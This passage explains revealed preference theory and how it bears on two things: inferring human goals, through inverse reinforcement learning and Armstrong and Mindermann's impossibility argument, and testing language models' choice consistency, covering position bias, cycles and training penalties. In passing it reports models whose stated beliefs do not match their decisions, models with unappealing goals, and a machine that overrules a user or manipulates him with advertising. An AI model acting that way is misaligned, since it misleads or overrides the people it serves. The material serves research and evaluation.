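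This answer depends on how often each menu appears in the data. If Boris had taken salad over soup on three separate days, the ordering soup, pasta, salad would score 3 and the ordering salad, soup, pasta only 2. The observer would then conclude that he likes salad best and made his mistakes on other menus. For Carla, two orderings already tie with a score of 1. They rank soup and pasta differently, and these are the two dishes that unambiguous choice leaves unranked.

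### Comparing the answers for Boris

The table shows which dish each method ranks higher in each pair. A dash means that the method does not rank the two dishes. For shortlisting, the table shows the ranking by the second criterion.

| Method | Soup or pasta | Pasta or salad | Soup or salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice | Soup | Pasta | – |
| Closest ordering | Soup | Pasta | Soup |
| Attention filter | Soup | – | – |
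| Competition filter | – | – | Salad |
| Both attention conditions | Soup | Salad | Salad |
| Shortlisting, any criteria | – | – | Salad |
| Shortlisting, transitive criteria | Soup | Salad | Salad |

No method ranks pasta above soup, so the canteen can rule out pasta as Boris's standing order when it has soup. Whether it should pick soup or salad depends on which of his choices it takes to reveal his preference. If it looks for the closest ordering, it disregards his choice of salad over soup, because only that choice conflicts with the rest. With a competition filter, that choice is the only informative one, since he must have noticed the soup and rejected it. With an attention filter, he may have overlooked the soup that day.

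Shortlisting also does not determine which of Boris's two criteria the canteen should follow. The table uses the second, which was health in the earlier example. An adviser who thinks Boris cares mainly about value for money should give more weight to the first, which ranks pasta above salad.

### How much the models reveal

Under the attention and shortlisting models, consistent choices like Anna's reveal no preference. In *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2024) call this paradoxical because economists introduced the models to generalize rational choice.

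They show that inconsistency is often not enough either. Under both attention models and the general version of shortlisting, the observer can conclude that x is better than something only if the person violated WARP by reversing a choice between x and another option. Cycles without such a reversal reveal nothing. An observer who had seen only Boris's choices from pairs could not have ranked any two dishes under any of these models.

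Freer and Nosratabadi measured the problem in an experiment with 113 students at Waseda University in Japan. The students chose from 20 menus, each offering two to eight of ten payment plans. Every plan paid 2,400 yen (about $16) in instalments over five months. About a third of the students made choices that fitted a single ordering, and those choices revealed an average of 63% of the 45 possible comparisons between plans. The attention and shortlisting models fitted many more students, but under those models the choices revealed at most 2% of the comparisons, less than one per student.

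These averages include the consistent students, about whom the models provide no information. But leaving those students out would raise the figure to 5% at most, so their inclusion does not explain most of the gap.

The observer can infer many more preferences by assuming that people always consider at least two options, because every choice from a pair then reveals a preference. Under this assumption, Carla's choices imply that she prefers soup to pasta and pasta to salad, and that she overlooked the soup on the full menu. In the experiment, the assumption raised the share of comparisons revealed to about 20% and hardly reduced the number of students whose choices fitted each model. The increase was similar for all the models, including one with no other restriction on attention, so most of the information came from this assumption rather than from the rules about how attention changes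 between menus.

The assumption does not help with Boris, whose choices from pairs form a cycle. The students' choices also give little reason to accept or reject this assumption about what people consider, because they fitted the models almost equally well with and without it.

Akgün and Gerasimou discarded attention explanations with needlessly small consideration sets. They in effect assumed that people notice as much as their choices allow, which the choices themselves do not show. In the dress experiment, discarding these explanations reduced the average number of attention-filter explanations per person from 1,932 to 8. It left two people with only one explanation, and so a single ordering.

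### Whether there is a preference to recover

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim objects to defining welfare by underlying objectives because this may require assumptions that nobody can verify. For example, Boris's four choices can be explained by his liking soup best or by his liking salad best. Bernheim defends unambiguous choice by arguing that it relies only on what people choose.

A supporter of the model-based approach can reply that trusting every choice is also a substantial assumption. If Sam always chooses wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado cream, unambiguous choice ranks wasabi above the other available options. In such cases, making no assumptions about what he noticed or believed leads to worse advice.

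Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether there is an underlying ordering. They criticize the idea that each of us has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which economists can find by removing the effects of psychological mistakes. If Boris takes whichever of soup and salad is nearer the till, an economist can call this a bias, but it does not follow that he would prefer one of them if the layout had no effect on him. Sugden would instead judge policies by the opportunities they give people. By that standard, the canteen serves Boris better by offering more dishes, whichever he takes.

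That approach does not tell the canteen which dish to make the default. A compromise is to trust only some choices. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* compares two ways of doing this, using the example of Norah, who is choosing a snack. An observer who trusts only choices that stay the same across contexts and times cannot say which snack is better for her. An observer who trusts only choices made after rational deliberation may get an answer, but needs evidence about how Norah came to choose. In Boris's case, this second observer would ask whether he compared the soup and salad or grabbed the salad in a rush.

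### Machines that infer what people want

Engineers face the same problem when they want a machine to learn a person's goals by watching what she does. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from her behaviour. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it. Most of these methods assume that she maximizes her reward, perhaps with some random error.

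Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. An explanation of the person's behaviour π is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

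Every reward function is then part of some explanation, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. Boris's four choices, for example, fit all of these:

| What Boris wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Soup most, then pasta, then salad | He takes the best dish, apart from one slip between soup and salad |
| Salad most, then pasta, then soup | He takes the worst dish, apart from the same slip |
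| To take exactly the dish he does take from each menu | He always gets what he wants |
| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed list of four choices |

More observations of the same kind would not help, because the problem remains even if the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. The problem is also more serious than having many utility functions that represent one ordering. The canteen would make the same choice about what to serve Boris whichever of those functions it used, but a reversed ranking would lead it to make the opposite choice.

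A machine that acts on the wrong explanation can do great harm. Its regret is how far the reward it obtains for the person falls short of the most it could have obtained. If any reward function is possible, then whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation.

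Suppose a program writes out some explanation (p, R). By adding an instruction to apply p to R, a programmer gets the person's behaviour π. A few more lines turn π into a planner that ignores all rewards and always produces π, and another line sets the reward to zero everywhere. This gives the last explanation in the table. If K is the length of the shortest program and c the length of the added lines, then

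K(planner that always produces π, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Because this holds for every explanation of π, the empty explanation is at most c longer than the simplest one. A similar argument applies to the explanation in which the person wants exactly what she does.

Reversing an explanation is just as easy. The programmer puts a minus sign in front of the reward and makes the planner reverse whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel out, leaving the behaviour the same. Favouring short programs therefore cannot help us distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and always plans backwards.

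Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, for instance, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures and individuals, so the observed behaviour does not determine them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and state it as a conjecture.

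The results on simplicity depend on the programming language, because a programmer could invent one in which the reasonable explanation can be written in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that, like ordinary ones, can express steps such as reversing a sign in a few lines. They also show that measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length still does not favor the reasonable explanation.

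### Assumptions that could solve the problem

To infer what someone wants, a machine needs assumptions about rewards or planners that it cannot learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Revealed preference theory makes the very strong normative assumption that the agent always takes the best available option. Under that assumption, no preference ordering fits Boris's choices, so an observer who wants to learn his preferences has to assume something weaker.

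A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If soup is worth 2 to a customer and salad 1, she takes soup with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. This is Luce's model with weights of e² and e. The assumption rules out people who consistently choose what they like least, since it makes better options more likely. But it can mislead a machine when errors are systematic. If a customer likes salad best but always overlooks it when pasta is available, each choice of pasta raises the probability the machine assigns to her disliking salad.

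In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues tried to infer people's preferences together with two biases, short-sighted planning and a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. This works only if the machine's list of possible biases includes the ones the person has. More flexible methods start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour, or learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known. In Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment, for example, everyone wanted the largest sum of money, so an observer could learn how people searched, but she would still have to assume that they search for lunch in a similar way.

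A machine might also infer an agent's preferences from its internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, from the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the observer correctly understands what each part of the program represents, which is much harder to do for a human brain.

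These assumptions also determine when a machine should overrule someone. If it concludes that Boris's choice of salad was a slip, it may bring him soup when he asks for salad. It may also show him an advertisement for salad, see him buy some, and conclude that he likes it. But the purchase is also consistent with his still preferring soup and the advertisement having manipulated him.

Economists have long treated recovering preferences from choices as a problem of identification, meaning whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls identification the defining challenge for those who work with observed behaviour, whereas engineers have usually taken the reward as given and looked for the best way to obtain it.

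## Testing language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next words in a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Businesses now use these models to negotiate, prepare lending decisions and advise households on savings, so it matters whether their choices are consistent. Models are also convenient to test, because a tester can offer a model all 1,013 possible menus of two or more dishes from a canteen's ten, and repeat each menu a hundred times.

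### Deciding what counts as one agent

Anyone testing a language model has to decide what counts as the agent, whereas a person is the same agent at lunch and at work. The agent could be the trained model, the model together with the instructions a business gives it, or the model in a single conversation.

Suppose a model orders lunch for people. It picks salad over a soup made with beef stock when ordering for a vegetarian, but picks the soup for someone with a cold. These choices contradict each other if the agent is the program, but not if the same program with different instructions is a different agent. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for a whole batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, because it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree. But if the model's choice changes when the tester only rewords the question, Andrews counts this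 as a violation. Rewording gives the model no reason to order differently, whereas a change of customer does, and the same reasoning applied to the polite dinner guest.

Giving a model a role can also make its choices less consistent. Andrews reports that in *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (2025), Wen found that models given roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" satisfied GARP, the no-cycle condition for purchases, substantially less often. A business that plans to give a model a role should therefore test it in that role.

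What should count as one agent also depends on the tester's purpose. Suppose three copies of a model manage one customer's holdings, which include x. The first copy ranks x above y above z, the second y above z above x, and the third z above x above y. Each copy is consistent, but a trader can charge a small fee for each of three trades, giving the third copy z for x, the second y for z, and the first x for y. The customer ends up with x again, three fees poorer. The tester should treat the three copies as one agent if the aim is to protect the customer, but separately if it is to predict what one copy will do next.

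### Asking for a choice

The tester can ask each question in a new conversation or ask them all in one. In a shared conversation, the model can repeat its earlier answers or adjust to them. Separate conversations show whether the same preference appears each time. A shared conversation is the better test of an assistant that will handle a long series of decisions for the same user.

The order and labels of the options also affect a model's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) therefore presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings, gave the options random labels, and repeated each version several times. Without such precautions, a model can look perfectly consistent while ignoring what the options are. For example, if the tester always lists soup before pasta and pasta before salad, a model that always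 picks the first option will appear to prefer soup to pasta and pasta to salad.

Repeated answers are not always necessary. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. Before each token, it calculates a score for every token it could write next. If the only valid answers are "A" and "B", the tester can work out the probability of each from its score. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the usual formula is a random utility model, in which each choice maximizes an ordering drawn from a fixed distribution:

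P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ).

Here uᵢ is the score of answer i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random as it rises. The formula is Luce's model with weights of e^(uᵢ/τ). If soup has a score of 2 and salad a score of 1, the model picks soup 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2.

A model's scores rank the possible answers to any one prompt, so a tester has to compare answers to different prompts to find a cycle. Temperature can affect the result. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x with probability 0.7 each. These probabilities add up to 2.1, which is above the limit of 2 for random utility. At a temperature of 2, each probability falls to about 0.6 and the sum to 1.8, so the same model passes. Its more frequent choices still form a cycle, because temperature does not change which option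 in a pair has the higher score.

Reading the first token has two drawbacks. It records an answer that the model gives before any reasoning, and it requires scores that some companies do not disclose. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) had to leave out Claude because Anthropic does not disclose them. Buchanan and Foster included two Claude models by sampling their answers many times.

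### Early tests with budgets

The earliest of the well-known budget tests is *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), by Chen, Liu and colleagues. As Andrews describes it, they asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four domains: risk, payments over time, sharing with others, and food. They then calculated the CCEI, the largest share of each budget that can be kept without leaving any violations of GARP. The average CCEI was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than for people in similar experiments.

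GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the test used only two goods and fairly few budgets. With two goods, the test could not have found a cycle like the one in Boris's purchases of soup, pasta and salad, which violated GARP but not WARP. Andrews considers the test powerful enough for its purpose, but expects a test with more goods and budgets to be more demanding. For comparison, the 154 people in the three-good experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev used had an average CCEI of 0.870 over 50 budgets.

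*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) extended GARP tests to moral choices and, according to Andrews, found that models differed. One model's high score on grocery choices is therefore not enough to predict how another model will choose between, say, honesty and kindness.

### Fitting a utility function

A tester can also ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then look for utilities that predict its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). In their statistical model, each outcome has a score, random noise is added to both scores, and the language model chooses the outcome with the higher total. According to Andrews, they found that larger language models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but sometimes have unappealing goals.

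The procedure always produces scores, even when the choices form a cycle. Suppose a model chooses soup over pasta 70% of the time, and chooses pasta over salad and salad over soup just as often. Each dish wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal, and the tester might conclude that the model is indifferent. To notice the cycle, she has to check how well the scores predict the choices within each pair.

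Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested earlier claims of coherence by systematically varying the forced choices. They concluded that these claims may have been overstated, although models were less incoherent when they had time to reason. Andrews reports that *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak and colleagues, 2026) similarly found widespread violations of the expected-utility axioms, but substantially fewer when models used extra tokens to reason before answering.

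One of those axioms is independence, which is different from Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, she should still prefer A when a coin toss decides whether she gets the lottery she picked or some third lottery C. The coin toss affects both choices equally, so it gives her no reason to switch.

Inconsistent answers can also cost money. In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructed trades that exploit models' cyclic preferences, and sets of bets, called Dutch books, that exploit their incoherent probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60% too. It should then be willing to pay 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells it both bets collects £1.20 and pays out £1 whether or not it rains.

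### Consistent about money, sensitive to position

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in June 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4. None of them reasoned before answering. Each question gave the expected return of two investment portfolios and the standard deviation of their returns, a measure of risk, and the model answered with a single letter. The table gives the range of average scores, where 1 is perfect.

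| Property | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches indifference somewhere as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1 | 1 |
| Has no cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 | 1 |
| Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0 | 0.836 |
| Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

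The models did well on the first three properties, which concern the portfolios themselves. A model choosing at random would score about 0.5 for avoiding cycles, because this test uses only cases where the first two choices imply what the third should be.

The models did worse on the last two, where the change to the menu should have made no difference. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, meaning they nearly always gave the same letter. The best score, 0.836, corresponds to a split of about 58% to 42% between the two letters. Choosing by position is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide the outcome when they are nearly equal in value.

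The third portfolio in the last test had a lower return and higher risk than both of the others, so adding it should not have changed the odds between them. A score of 0.5 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of three, and five models scored below that. Such a change violates Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives. It does not show an attraction effect, which requires a decoy that is worse than only one of the two options. Adding the third portfolio mostly changed how strongly models favoured a portfolio, and seldom changed which one they favoured.

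Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes both failures, because models with one tend to have the other. But the correlation across their twelve pairs of scores is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, scored 0 for identical portfolios but 0.802 when a third was added.

The transitivity scores also depend on a correction for position. Suppose a model scores soup 0.5 higher than salad based on the dishes themselves, and adds 2 to whichever dish is listed first. Soup then leads by 2.5 when it is listed first, and salad leads by 1.5 when it is listed first. Half the difference between these leads is 0.5, the effect of the dishes alone. This is a good way to measure what the model favours apart from position, but a user sees the options in only one order, and the model would choose whichever dish came first.

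### How averaging can create an ordering

Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The experiment had six sets of acts, from the most to the least severe, and the seven acts in each set formed 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues tested the two presentation orders separately, which gave 60 sets of choice probabilities across the five models.

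| Condition | Sets that satisfied it (of 60) |
|---|---|
| The more likely choices form an ordering | 36 |
| They form an ordering, and each has a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| The probabilities fit random utility | 13 |

The first result is much better than chance, since a model that picked each answer at random would form an ordering of seven acts once in 416 attempts. GPT-5.2 did best, forming an ordering in ten of its twelve sets, six of them at the 90% level.

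But in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking or the violations. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care worst in the first order and second-least bad in the reverse order, and most of its ranking reversed. If a model always picks the first option, reversing every pair also reverses its ranking, so a tendency to pick by position could produce reversals like this.

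When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models now had an ordering and fitted random utility. All four ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad, as most people do. Gemini fitted random utility after averaging, although none of its twelve separate sets did.

A made-up example with three options shows how this can happen.

| Choice | Probability, first order | Probability, reverse order | Average |
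|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| y over z | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| z over x | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.65 |

In each presentation order, the more likely choices form a cycle, and the sum is outside the range of 1 to 2 that random utility allows. The averages rank x above y above z and sum to 1.65, so they pass both tests, although the model's more likely choices don't follow that ranking in either order.

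The shared ranking also has a simpler explanation than shared values. In every set, human raters had judged the violation of physical care more severe than the violation of loyalty, so the models may have been responding to how bad each act was, whichever principle it violated. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that they did not check whether the models agreed with the human ratings.

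### One ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues asked whether a single noisy ordering could explain a model's inconsistent answers. They gave seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four tasks with 50 items each:

- which of two jokes is funnier;
- which of two people a runaway car should hit;
- which of two American cities has more people;
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

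Suppose each option has one score, and independent noise of the same kind affects every score. If a model chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the answers fell short of this condition and found that, in nearly all cases, chance could not account for the shortfall. The violations remained within a single wording and presentation order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

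They use "random utility model" to mean a model with one score per option and independent noise, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The agent in the earlier example would fail their test because she chose x over y, y over z and z over x 60% of the time each, even though she drew a transitive ordering every time. A model that fails the test may therefore be switching between several transitive orderings.

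To test that possibility, they fitted a mixture. The model first draws one of up to five sets of scores, where set k has probability πₖ. It then chooses at random with probability αₖ and otherwise follows Luce's model. The probability of choosing i over j is

Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) e^(θᵢₖ)/(e^(θᵢₖ) + e^(θⱼₖ))],

where θᵢₖ is the score of option i in set k. The random part allows for models that decline to choose between two people and say they are picking one at random.

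As Kalai and colleagues showed, enough orderings can explain any choices, so a good fit is weak evidence. Chawla and colleagues therefore left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the omitted pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did. It did best on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations.

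They measured the number of orderings in use with a figure that is 2 when two sets of scores are equally likely, and about 1.4 when one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%. For the car dilemmas, the figure was 1.0 for Gemma 4, a 2026 model from Google, and 2.9 for Qwen 3.6, a 2026 model from Alibaba. It was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, close to the method's maximum of five. The DeepSeek figure is doubtful because the method became less reliable in simulations with five sets of scores.

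Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". Its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and its later training combines the judgements of many people. But the results on facts suggest that a model's sets of scores can also differ because it is confused. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in population under two of its sets of scores and 41st under the main one, when it is actually 19th. A mixture also cannot explain every violation. Chawla and colleagues report significant violations for every model and task, but for Gemma 4 the method found only one set of scores on three of the four tasks. They also acknowledge that noise affecting several options at once could look like a mixture, and that they have not checked the sets of scores against anything inside the models.

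Whether a model has one preference ordering or several matters to users because they normally get one answer, which may come from an ordering quite unlike the average. Two models with similar average rankings can still contain orderings that disagree.

### What a model says and what it does

In most of these tests, the model names an option, but its choice has no consequences. A model that can place orders or move money may act differently from how it answers, so the tester should also compare its statements with its actions. She could ask a purchasing assistant how it ranks price, quality and delivery time, then give it a budget and see what it buys. If it ranks quality first but always buys the cheapest item, its purchases are the better guide to what it will buy next.

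Andrews describes one such test. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and checked whether these explained the models' decisions. Often they did not. For instance, a model might put the chance of rain at 80% and still choose not to take an umbrella. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly found that the values models report do not predict their later judgements.

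A model that acts on someone's behalf usually starts from an existing situation, such as a customer's current supplier or pension plan. The portfolio, moral and pairwise experiments above did not include a current option. To test for status quo bias, the tester can use the same design as for people, but she should also vary the order of the options independently of which one is current. If the current option always comes first, she cannot distinguish a model that favors the current option from one that favors whichever option is listed first.

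### Penalizing inconsistency during training

Developers could also use these tests to train models. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce some measure of error. Andrews proposes adding a penalty for inconsistency to that measure. The developer generates budgets, asks the model to divide them, calculates the CCEI and adds 1 − CCEI, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the error. For the earlier purchases of (4, 2) and (2, 4), which have a CCEI of 0.8, the penalty would be 0.2 times the weight. The developer doesn't have to specify what the model should buy, because the test compares the model's answers only with one another.

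The penalty can miss a violation because the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Andrews avoids the exact ties that cause this by drawing prices at random, so that such ties have probability zero. Any violation then remains when all the budgets shrink very slightly, so the CCEI must be below 1.

This remedy assumes that each choice depends only on its own prices and income, so the developer should present each budget in a new conversation. It also assumes that the prices for different budgets are independent. Andrews suggests using a second model to look for budgets that expose inconsistencies, but the guarantee no longer applies if that model chooses prices in response to earlier answers.

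Andrews proposes similar penalties for beliefs and for choices under uncertainty. For beliefs, the penalty is the largest profit a trader could guarantee per pound of total stakes. The penalty is 0.1 for the model that gave rain and no rain 60% each, since the trader makes 20p on two £1 bets.

For choices under uncertainty, the penalty is based on SARSEU, the test for subjective expected utility that compares pairs of larger and smaller payoffs. The developer picks a number e between 0 and 1 and keeps only the pairs in which e times the larger payoff exceeds the smaller one. The penalty is 1 − E, where E is the highest e at which no violation remains. The agent who bought payoffs of (2, 2) and then (8, 0) violated SARSEU through two pairs, 8 > 2 and 2 > 0. The first pair drops out when e falls to 0.25, because 0.25 × 8 is no more than 2, so E is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.75. Unlike 1 − CCEI,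 this penalty is zero only when the choices satisfy the condition being tested.

Andrews does not report any training with these penalties. Aguiar and Kashaev object that a penalty may disturb training in unexpected ways, that the developer has to decide how heavily to weight it, and that the CCEI is too unreliable a measure to train on. A model can also avoid the penalty without weighing the options. For example, a model that always spends everything on the first good in a list that never changes satisfies GARP perfectly. Shuffling the goods would expose this rule, but not a rule of always spending half the money on each of two goods.

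### Training on consistent purchases

Aguiar and Kashaev instead put consistency into the training data. They trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers and does not process language, to predict what people would buy.

The researchers first generated 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, a program drew random prices, then divided the budget at random until the result was consistent under GARP with that consumer's earlier purchases. They trained Chronos-2 on 40,000 of these consumers and used the other 10,000 to check its progress. The training left the original model unchanged and added adjustable values equal to 1–2% of its size.

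They then tested it on the 154 people from the three-good experiment, most of whom had violated GARP. Given each person's first 35 purchases and the upcoming prices, the model predicted what that person would buy next. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles.

| Purchases predicted | Original model | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
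| 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The trained model predicted ten purchases more accurately for 121 people and less accurately for 33. Its accuracy was higher for people with a higher CCEI (a correlation of 0.46), but its predictions were also better for many who violated GARP.

These gains may not come from the consistency of the artificial purchases, which also taught the model that people spend a fixed budget and that a more expensive good uses up more of it. Separating these effects would require training another copy of the model on purchases that use up the budget but violate GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev do not report this comparison, or whether the trained model's own forecasts satisfy GARP. The experiment therefore shows that this training improves forecasts of what people buy, but not that similar training would make a language model's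 own choices consistent.

### Consistent choices and bad aims

An assistant that always orders Anna the available dish she likes least passes every test of consistency, as does Rubinstein and Salant's person who always does what makes him least happy. A penalty for inconsistency would not change the assistant's behaviour, because its penalty is already zero.

Reducing the penalty can make an inconsistent assistant better or worse. An assistant that follows Anna's ordering on some menus and the reverse on others could become consistent by always following her ordering or by always reversing it, and the penalty is the same either way. The developer needs other information to tell the two apart, such as Anna's own judgement of her lunches.

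Buchanan and Foster showed in practice that very different preferences can pass nearly the same tests. They estimated each model's attitude to risk by assuming that it values a portfolio at μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. They then trained two versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with target β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. The training adjusted each version until the gap between its scores for the two answers was close to the gap that its target implied.

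On new menus, the two versions had estimated values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. These are close to the targets, although each misses by more than three standard errors. Both versions always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk, and they scored 1 and 0.958 for avoiding cycles. Their advice could still differ greatly. Suppose a saver can choose between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and 12% with a standard deviation of 45%. At the target values, the first version would take the riskier portfolio and the second would take the safer one. However consistent the first version is, its choice would be bad for someone who needs the money for a house next year.

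A supervisor therefore has to look at which preferences fit a model's choices, as well as whether any do. Andrews suggests first testing the choices for consistency, then examining the beliefs and utility functions that could explain them. A follow-up paper by Yamin and colleagues, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), takes up the second step. It estimates utility functions from the choices language models make in diagnostic tasks, and studies how to steer the models towards objectives a user specifies.
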